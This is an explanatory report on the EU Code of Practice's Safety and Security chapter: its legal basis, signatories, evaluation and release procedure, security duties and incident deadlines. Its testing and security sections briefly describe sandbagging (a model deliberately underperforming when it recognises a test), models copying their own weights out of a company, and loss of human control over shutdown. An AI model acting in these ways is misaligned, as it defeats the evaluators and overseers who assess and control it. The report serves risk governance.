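# The Safety and Security Chapter of the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI

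## What the chapter is, how it was written and who signed it

The Safety and Security chapter is one of three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code), a voluntary document that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. The Code is meant to help companies comply with the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for every provider, meaning every company that develops a general-purpose AI model and places it on the EU market. The Safety and Security chapter is for the small number of providers with the most advanced models. It has ten Commitments, which divide into more detailed Measures, plus a glossary and four appendices. A provider that signs it promises to write a standing policy for severe risks, to decide before each release whether the model's risks are acceptable,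 and to report its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers.

A company that has not signed owes nothing under the chapter. It may still owe a good deal under the Act.

### The legal chain

Article 3(65) of the Act defines systemic risk, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, splits that definition into three tests. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other companies build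 on it. A model that finds and exploits unknown software flaws better than any predecessor probably passes all three tests, while one that drafts phishing emails no better than much older models fails the first, however many emails people send with it.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a model matches the frontier, so Article 51 adds a compute threshold. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 by Meta's figures, nearly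 four times the threshold.

The presumption applies only to models above the threshold. A provider of such a model can argue that it does not present systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The fixed number is in some tension with a definition tied to the most advanced models, because a model above 10^25 can be well behind the best models two years later. The Commission can change the threshold, and in its questions and answers on the final Code it writes only that the Act "currently" presumes systemic risk above it.

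Article 55 sets the duties for these models. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) lists them as model evaluations, adversarial testing, assessing and mitigating risks, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity against theft and misuse. Article 55 contains little more detail than this. It sets no standard for a good evaluation and no level at which a risk is low enough. Article 56 provides for codes of practice to supply the missing detail, and the chapter is part of the resulting code.

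Providers have owed these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The provider of a model launched in autumn 2025 had to comply from the first day, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. The provider of a model launched now must comply from launch and can be fined for failing to do so. The recent amendments to the Act did not change these dates. The postponements in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) concern high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category.

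### What a signature does

Signing gives a provider an accepted way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. But under the chapter's first objective, adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Following a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would do more, because it creates a presumption of conformity under Article 55. The March 2025 draft, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), described the Code as a possible bridge until such a standard exists.

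In principle, then, the AI Office could find that a signatory had followed every Measure and still breached Article 55. This seems unlikely in practice because, according to its *General FAQ* on signing, the European Commission will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code. The main benefit of signing is probably that the provider and the regulator argue about a forty-page text with defined terms instead of one short article of law.

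To join the Code, someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, signs a form and emails it to the AI Office. There is no deadline, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A provider may also opt out of individual chapters, but it then loses the benefit of signing for the duties those chapters cover. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and, if the text changes, will invite signatories to sign again, so signing now does not commit a company to a stricter future version.

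The Commission also promised signatories leniency in the first year. Its questions and answers said that until August 2026 it would treat those who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, and would not reproach them for violating the Act. (The FAQ is more guarded, saying that the AI Office "will not necessarily" regard them as having broken their commitments.) The law firm William Fry objected in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this could create a two-tier system, because only signatories would be protected during that year. The firm's note gives 2 August 2025 as the date the protection ends, but that is when it started. The objection is also somewhat weaker because no one could be fined in that year. Still, non-signatories have no comparable assurance about how the Commission will later view their conduct in those months.

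### Thirteen authors and three drafts

The AI Office did not write the Code itself. It appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and launched the process in July 2024. Working Group 1 wrote the transparency and copyright chapters, and the other nine people wrote the chapter on safety and security:

| Working group | Chair | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
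| 2, risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3, technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4, governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

Bengio is a Turing Award-winning computer scientist and one of the best-known voices on catastrophic AI risk. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose them for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests.

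They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The process had over 1,400 participants from industry, academia, civil society, rightsholders and member states. Oliver and colleagues count 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, a total of 1,117. The Commission counts over 1,600 overall, so if the two tallies cover the same kind of submission, the third draft drew more than 480, the most of any round.

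The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, which was finished almost ten weeks late. Andrews notes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the text arrived after months of negotiation and three weeks before the duties took effect, which left providers little time to read it and decide whether to sign.

Between March and July the chapter shrank from sixteen Commitments to ten. Most of this was consolidation:

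| Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|
| II.1 Framework; II.2 assessment along the lifecycle; II.9 adequacy assessments | Commitment 1 |
| II.3 risk identification | Commitment 2 |
| II.4 risk analysis; II.11 independent external assessors | Commitment 3, with Appendix 3.5 |
| II.5 risk acceptance | Commitment 4 |
| II.6 safety mitigations | Commitment 5 |
| II.7 security mitigations | Commitment 6 |
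| II.8 Model Reports | Commitment 7 |
| II.10 responsibility; II.13 non-retaliation | Commitment 8 |
| II.12 serious incidents | Commitment 9 |
| II.15 documentation; II.16 public transparency | Commitment 10 |
| II.14 notifications | Measures 1.4 and 7.7 |

Two of the mergers weakened earlier Commitments. Non-retaliation against workers who take concerns to the AI Office used to be a separate Commitment. The closest provision is now a Measure on "healthy risk culture", although the EU's whistleblower directive applies regardless.

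The requirement for external evaluation changed more. The third draft required signatories to obtain independent external assessments of systemic risk, including model evaluations, before release, unless the model could count as sufficiently safe. In the final text, an appendix requires only that external evaluators conduct model evaluations before release. An evaluator can therefore report that a model helps novices with a dangerous protocol without having a say in whether that makes the model too risky to release. A provider is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a model that qualifies as a safe reference. It is also exempt if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any, but it must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

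The list of risks that every signatory must examine did not change in the last round. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The more consequential cut was an earlier one, of large-scale discrimination, which was on the first draft's list but by March 2025 had moved to a set of further risks for potential consideration. That month, members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest against making the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary, the Financial Times reported. The final text partly addresses their objection. It gives discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and a dozen or so other concerns as examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their own list of possible systemic risks. A provider must consider these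 concerns but, unlike with the four named risks, may conclude that none is systemic for its model.

The chairs ran separate workshops for providers, alongside working groups open to a wider range of participants, according to Oliver and colleagues. In the same draft, the chairs dropped key performance indicators, the numerical measures for each Commitment, and told readers not to expect them back. They presented the change as a simplification that came with sharper reporting duties. The published drafts don't show which submissions led to which changes, so outsiders can't tell from them whether providers prompted this one.

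### The signatories

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 signatories of the full Code. Its list of 1 August 2026, the day before enforcement began, had 21, and the number was the same in September. Eight signatories, none of them a major developer, were no longer listed (Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing), and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The Commission gave no reason for the changes. The eight may have withdrawn, or the AI Office may have removed organisations that were never likely to place a large model on the market.

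The number of signatories is a poor guide to the chapter's reach, because any current or future provider of a general-purpose model can sign the Code. Even a company with no systemic-risk model can sign this chapter if it specifies which of its models it will treat as systemic-risk models. Article 52(6) of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No such list seems to be public yet, so what follows is inference.

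Anthropic, Google and OpenAI clearly have such models. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI very plausibly do, since all three train their own large models. The remaining fifteen are Aleph Alpha, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, IBM, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. Of these, Cohere and IBM are perhaps the closest to having one. Most of the others build smaller or specialised models, such as image generators, so the chapters that matter for them are those on transparency and copyright. The safety and security chapter therefore matters in practice for roughly seven companies, including xAI, which signed only that chapter.

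Signatories also have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs to help ensure that the Code is applied coherently. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt with the safety and copyright chapters. Many of the safety chapter's requirements depend on the interpretation of words like "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so signatories benefit from hearing the regulator explain how it reads them. Some signatories have also begun to explain their practices publicly. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), published two days before enforcement started, covers OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work lines up with the Code.

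### xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign the Safety and Security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety, that other parts of the Act and the Code were harmful to innovation, and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. This position had not moved by September 2026. The company, now SpaceXAI, did start to put invisible watermarks in text from its Grok models in November, and gave the AI Act as its reason, according to IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026). But that almost certainly answers the Act's separate rules on marking AI-generated content, which have a code of practice of their own.

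Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, announced the decision in July 2025, saying that the Code introduced legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that went far beyond the scope of the Act. Meta is still not on the September 2026 list of signatories. However, De Biase (2026) reports in *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti* that Meta accepted the EU code on labelling AI-generated content.

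Meta's refusal to sign matters more now than it did in 2025. In October 2026 Meta released Muse Wonder, which it says matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. If that is true, Article 55 will apply in full once Meta places the model on the EU market, whether or not it publishes the weights. Free and open models escape some documentation duties, but models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. A month later, Constantin (2026) argued in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's duties under the Act depend on whether it publishes the weights. That is right for Article 53, which covers general-purpose models at large, but not for a frontier model. Muse Wonder may reach the EU market soon, because it is due to power the paid version of Meta's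 Muse agent. On 30 November the Commission confirmed that Meta had told it of the agent's coming EU launch, according to Κωστάκη (2026), in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν*.

No Chinese developer is on the list. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all make widely used models, and the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. We can only guess at their reasons, but one may be that some of them could argue the chapter did not apply to them when it was published. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. Newer Chinese models may well have crossed the threshold, and the Commission could designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

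A provider that has a systemic-risk model but has not signed the Code must demonstrate compliance by "other adequate means". According to the Commission's FAQ, it has to tell the AI Office what measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It should also expect more requests for information and for access to evaluate its models, since the AI Office will know less about how it operates.

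### Does the Code go further than the Act?

Kaplan's second reason is the more serious, and the Commission answers it directly: "The Code does not impose obligations." On this view, the Code is guidance on existing duties and does not extend them or create new ones.

This is formally correct. Meta broke no rule by declining to sign, and any breach that the Commission might one day find would be a breach of the Act. But the answer is less complete on substance, because the chapter is stricter than the Act's recitals on external evaluation. Under recital 114, adversarial testing can be done through "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, whereas the chapter requires outside evaluators unless one of the two grounds described above applies. This is defensible as a reading of what a state-of-the-art evaluation requires, but the recital's wording does not demand it. The four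 named risks are easier to defend, because recital 110 mentions weapons, cyber capabilities, problems of control and disinformation. It also mentions discrimination, which the chapter's compulsory list omits, so on that point the list is narrower than the Act's own examples.

Meta's complaint is strongest when applied to the gap analysis. A company that rejects the Code because it requires too much may still have to explain to the AI Office, Measure by Measure, why it does something else. The Commission offers this comparison as an example and does not require it, so a provider could argue from the wording of Article 55 alone. It would then have to persuade a regulator that has already endorsed the Code as one detailed way to comply with that article.

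## How a provider decides whether a model may be released

Commitments 1 to 6 of the chapter set out a single decision procedure. A signatory first writes a standing policy, the Safety and Security Framework, for judging its models. For each model, it then identifies the risks, tests for them and compares the results with the limits in its Framework. If the model is over a limit, the signatory adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The signatory may release the model only once it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

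### The Framework

Much of the Framework can be high-level, but some contents are compulsory. The most important are the systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of risk that the provider defines. For each tier, the provider must describe the safeguards it would need once a model reaches that tier. The provider must also forecast when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached so far. It must give the forecast as either a range of dates or a probability distribution, and state its assumptions. If governments or other outsiders influence whether the provider proceeds, the Framework must explain how.

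The Framework also sets trigger points, when the provider runs lighter tests between full assessments. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests several, including every doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), the end of each round of post-training, and the point just before a model gets new tools. These tests can be automatic and don't have to meet the standards for full evaluations. If the results are worrying, the provider widens the assessment or runs a full one.

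The lighter tests matter most for models that a company uses only internally. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may not develop, use or sell a model while its risks are unacceptable. But the full assessment is compulsory only before the model goes on the market and at certain points afterwards. The provider must repeat it when events undermine the case for the model's safety and, with some exceptions, at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model internally for months with only the lighter tests, unless those tests gave it a reason to go further.

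A provider must have its Framework confirmed, meaning approved by the necessary people in the company, no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that a model meets the compute threshold or two weeks before that model goes on the market, whichever is earlier. The second date comes first only if the release is less than six weeks after the notification. That should be unusual. Under Article 52, as the European Commission summarises it, a provider must notify within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the relevant recital, developers plan large training runs and allocate the compute in advance. They can therefore often tell long before release that a model will meet the threshold.

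The provider must review the Framework every 12 months after release, or sooner if it has reason to think that it isn't following the Framework or that the Framework is no longer adequate. A near miss involving another company's similar model can be reason enough. The review has to consider how the provider's models will change over the next 12 months and record every departure from the Framework since the last review, with the reasons. The provider can update the Framework, including its tiers, but it has to explain each change in a changelog.

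### Which risks to assess

Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

| Risk | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier for malicious people to develop or much more harmful |
| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model |
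| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance by automating the search for vulnerabilities |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers |

These are largely traditional AI safety concerns, as *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out, and only the entry on manipulation touches on fundamental rights. That entry also partly overlaps with the systemic risks that large online platforms already assess under the Digital Services Act.

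The provider must identify any other risks from its own, wider list, which it compiles from past incidents, research and information from the AI Office. It then considers how each might arise. Sources of risk include the model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do, such as deceive) and its affordances (what its setting lets it do, such as control physical equipment). For example, a provider might list harm to users' mental health from very long conversations. It could drop this risk as not specific to frontier capabilities if much older models cause just as much of the same harm, but it should probably keep it if the harm grows with the model's skill at persuasion.

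For each remaining risk, the provider writes scenarios describing how the harm might happen. In one of METR's examples, a model maps the networks of a power grid and attacks several substations at once, causing outages of more than a week. The provider uses these scenarios to decide what to test for and how skilled an attacker to assume.

### Testing the model

Appendix 3 sets three quality standards for evaluations. A test has internal validity if its result is accurate for the conditions tested, which might require a large enough sample and a model that didn't see the answers in training. It has external validity if the result is a fair guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. It is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

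A model can also score low because the testers didn't draw out its full capabilities. Signatories must therefore match the skills of the people who might realistically misuse the model, and test it with the tools it will have in normal use. If the scenario involves a criminal group that fine-tunes the model and connects it to hacking software, a test in a plain chat window isn't enough. The testers must also reduce the chance of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse because it has recognised a test.

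Refusals can also make a model's score misleadingly low. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do, and presents this as a value judgement that looks like a technical one. The choice is cautious because it may overstate the model's abilities but is unlikely to understate them. A provider that counted refusals as failures would find it harder to comply with Appendix 3. The appendix requires providers to give their testers the means to find and fix refusals that artificially lower the estimate, and access, as appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

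The testers also need enough time to design, run and analyse their tests. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, though a provider could defend a shorter period for a familiar test.

Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless it qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified. The think tank interface had argued that external assessment should be the default and that only a failed four-week search should exempt a provider. The final text is close to this but also exempts similarly safe models. Evaluators may not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and the provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

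The AI Office is now working out which evaluators it would regard as qualified. It is developing a system that scores them on their qualifications and independence, and it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The Commission's *Call for participants*, from November, announces a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators, outsiders who get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. The chapter doesn't mention embedding, but it requires evaluations to be at least state of the art, so the standard they must meet could rise without any change to the text.

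After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released version, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the similarly-safe exemption applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on matters such as user data and disclosure, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

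### Tiers, margins and the rule against proceeding

The provider combines its scenarios and test results into an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability and a sum in euros, or a word like "moderate". The provider uses it in the main decision, where it compares the model with its own tiers.

Each tier must be measurable and refer at least to the model's capabilities. At least one tier must always remain that the model has not reached, so a company whose model reaches its highest tier has to define a new one. A model reaches METR's sample tier for cyber offence when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the company would monitor for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and check the identity of customers who want its advanced cyber capabilities.

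A provider must use risk tiers for the four specified systemic risks, but may use other criteria for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. Tiers are required for harmful manipulation, one of the four, even though it is perhaps as hard to measure as any of the other risks. METR's template leaves the manipulation tier blank for the company to fill in.

The provider must add a safety margin to its test results in case the model improves after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or the safeguards fail. The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk", but there is no formula for it. The provider must also judge the overall risk from the model, and it chooses the method for that too.

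Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, the signatory must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. It may therefore release the model with restrictions, for instance only to vetted customers, if they are enough to make the risks acceptable.

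### An invented release

Suppose a provider decides late in a training run to extend it past the compute threshold. It notifies the Commission on day 0 and plans to release the model on day 35. The Framework is due by day 21, two weeks before the release, because that is earlier than day 28, four weeks after the notification.

The company's cyber tier begins at a score of 50% on a set of hacking tasks, and the model scores 40%. Outsiders eventually scored up to 15 points higher with the company's earlier models than its own testers had before release, so the company adds 15 points to allow for under-elicitation. The adjusted score of 55% puts the model in the tier, so the company must first introduce the safeguards its Framework lists for that tier and then reassess the model.

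The reassessment has to show that the risk is acceptable with filters and identity checks in place, allowing for the chance that users get round them. The score doesn't have to fall below 50%, since these safeguards leave the underlying skill in place. Twenty business days of testing take about four weeks, so even if the tests began on day 0, the company would have roughly a week left for the safeguards and the second round. Unless it had built the safeguards earlier, it would probably have to postpone the release.

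With a margin of less than 10 points, none of this would have happened:

| Margin chosen | Adjusted score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40% | Below the tier |
| 5 points | 45% | Below the tier |
| 10 points | 50% | In the tier |
| 15 points | 55% | In the tier |

The model is in the tier if its score plus the margin reaches the threshold, so raising the threshold has the same effect as cutting the margin. If the company had kept its 15-point margin but started the tier at 60%, the model would again have been below the tier.

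### Safeguards and security

Commitment 5 covers safeguards against misuse and misbehaviour. Providers can choose from a list of examples that includes filtering training data, monitoring inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and opening access in stages. The safeguards must withstand attempts to break them and suit the way the provider releases the model. A filter on the provider's own servers has no effect when users run a downloaded copy of the model themselves, so a provider of open models needs either safeguards that still work after download or a good argument that it doesn't need them.

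Commitment 6 covers theft and unauthorised access. The provider sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences are meant to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, which the glossary defines as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but start with no access to the company.

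The goal must also cover insiders, including disgruntled employees and models that copy their own weights (the learned parameters) out of the company, and any other attackers the provider expects. This last group would include state intelligence services, which a leading developer could hardly claim not to expect. However, the text has no benchmark for them like the one for the ten professionals. To meet the goal, the provider encrypts the weights, registers every device that stores them, checks the backgrounds of staff with access, and takes other measures from Appendix 4. It may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

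A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing it. When a company releases a stronger open model, more closed models therefore become exempt, including those of other companies. The wording doesn't make clear whether a closed model is exempt if it is weaker in general but better at, say, virology. It probably shouldn't be, since signatories have to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose of managing systemic risk.

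### Models similar to an earlier one

A provider needs no external evaluators for a given risk, either before release or in later monitoring, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must raise no materially different scenarios, score no higher than the reference model on relevant light-weight benchmarks, and have no other known difference that would materially increase the risk.

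The reference model must have gone through the full assessment, unless it was on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 and there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The provider also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which in practice means one of its own models or perhaps some open ones. If the reference model later loses that status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

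This is sensible for a small, cheap version of an existing model. It is riskier over a long series of models, because the provider is allowed to disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" dynamic when companies measure risk against a baseline that keeps moving. If each model becomes the reference for the next, many negligible increases in risk could add up to a large one. The ban on material increases limits this, but it applies to each comparison separately.

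### Who sets the limits?

The main objection to this procedure is that providers choose their own test, threshold and margin, as the invented provider did. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, finds that providers have "considerable discretion" and that their different methods and baselines make results difficult to compare. Martino Lena adds that providers have discretion over what counts as an adequate justification. Mature safety-critical industries typically start from an explicit level of tolerable risk, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, whereas AI companies mostly use capability thresholds.

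The choice of method can matter as much as the choice of threshold. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks by the chapter's four risks and scored 18 models on them. Using worst-case aggregation instead of averages lowered the scores by 14 to 37 points. Their scale differs from the one in the invented example, but a change of that size could easily move a model across a threshold.

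CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, accepts that providers choose their own level of acceptable risk, but argues that they can't relax their criteria just before a release because they define them in advance. This constrains a company with an established Framework, which would have to explain any change in a changelog. The constraint is weaker for a company writing its first Framework on a tight schedule. In the example, 20 business days of testing would have to start by about day 7 to finish before the release, but the Framework isn't due until day 21, so the company could see two weeks of results before committing to a threshold.

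The duty to justify is more promising. A signatory must explain how its tiers ensure that each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and it must defend its margin in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The invented company can cite its record of 15-point errors. With that record, it would have had to explain a margin of 5 points. But the duty is somewhat circular, because the chapter doesn't define an acceptable risk. A company with no such record could argue for a small margin without contradicting anything.

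The glossary defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice is what providers themselves accept as best, so a signatory can't defend a weak evaluation by showing that its competitors do the same. The state-of-the-art standard applies directly to the evaluations, the risk modelling, the risk estimates and the Framework as a whole. The tiers and the margin only have to be "appropriate", but under one of the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

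On balance, the objection is right about the numbers companies choose but too strong about their methods. The AI Office has good grounds to reject a careless test or a margin that ignores the company's own history. It has much weaker grounds to reject either choice if two competent companies draw the line at 50% and 60% and both give plausible reasons. GovAI proposes that providers name specific responses for each capability threshold. That would make it clearer what a company has to do once its model crosses a threshold, although companies could still set their thresholds at different levels.

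## What the AI Office must be told, and how it enforces

The AI Office can object to a careless test or an unexplained margin only if it knows about it. Commitments 7 to 10 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* cover what a signatory must send the Office, who in the company is responsible for the risks, what the company must report after an incident, and how much of this it must publish.

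### The Model Report

A signatory must write a Safety and Security Model Report before placing a model on the market. The core of the report is a detailed justification of why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The signatory must also name the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, so the regulator knows in advance what would prove it wrong. The invented company in the previous section relied on filters and identity checks, so one such condition would be users finding a reliable way around the filters. If that happened, the company would have to update its report.

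The evidence goes into the same document. The provider reports all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, explains how it ran and scored the tests, and adds at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The samples might show that the model failed a hacking task because a tool crashed, not because it lacked the skill. With only five samples, a fault that affects one run in ten would be absent from all of them 59% of the time (0.9^5). The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it may not know that it needs them.

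If external evaluators tested the model, the provider attaches any available reports from them, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. If none did, the provider must show that one of the two exemptions applies. The provider also describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, and anything about the model that changes the wider risk picture. One example is a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, that has become harder for people to read.

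The provider must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Commitment 7 does not require the provider to wait for the AI Office to read or approve the report before releasing the model. The provider may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith and the provider promptly sends an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification and the changes to the risk picture, but not the detailed test results. If the invented company released its model on day 35, the results could arrive on day 56, after three weeks of public use.

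When something materially undermines the justification, the provider has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the report. If the provider plans to change a released model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the update before making the change. It must also update the reports for its most capable models on the market every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe for every identified risk. A company that replaces its best model every few months will probably seldom have to make a six-monthly update, since each new model needs its own report.

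### Responsibility and publication

Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for systemic risk into four roles. The chapter presumes that a signatory has complied if it fills them roughly as follows, in a way that suits its risks:

| Role | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company manages risk | A board committee or a suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
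| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking the process | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Advising the board on whether the process is adequate | For example a head of internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

Separating the roles in the second and third rows matters most because it stops the person who wants to launch a model from also checking its risk assessment. Small and mid-sized companies can use simpler arrangements. Whoever holds the roles must get enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the work.

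A company may depart from this model, but it is less clear what else would satisfy the Measure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concentrates on Measure 8.1, where the need for clarification is greatest. It interprets the Measure by its ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with priorities and a detailed checklist. The checklist is a recommendation, but a company that ignores it may find it harder to defend an unusual arrangement. The paper came late, on 28 October, almost three months after the Commission could start to impose fines.

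Signatories have to tell the public much less. Under Commitment 10, they publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards, and they need not publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe. The signatory is the first to judge what is necessary. Publication might be necessary, for example, if a company that builds products on the model needs to know which safeguards the model has. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years, but they have to give these only to the AI Office, and only on request.

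### Deadlines for serious incidents

Commitment 9 sets four deadlines for a first report, depending on what the model led to, directly or indirectly:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

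Each reporting deadline runs from when the signatory knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the signatory's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An incident is resolved once the signatory has repaired the harm, if possible, and has taken measures to assess and mitigate the related risks.

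For example, suppose a company learns on 1 March that its model has broken into a hospital's records. The first report is due by 6 March. If the company sends it that day, an update is due by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June.

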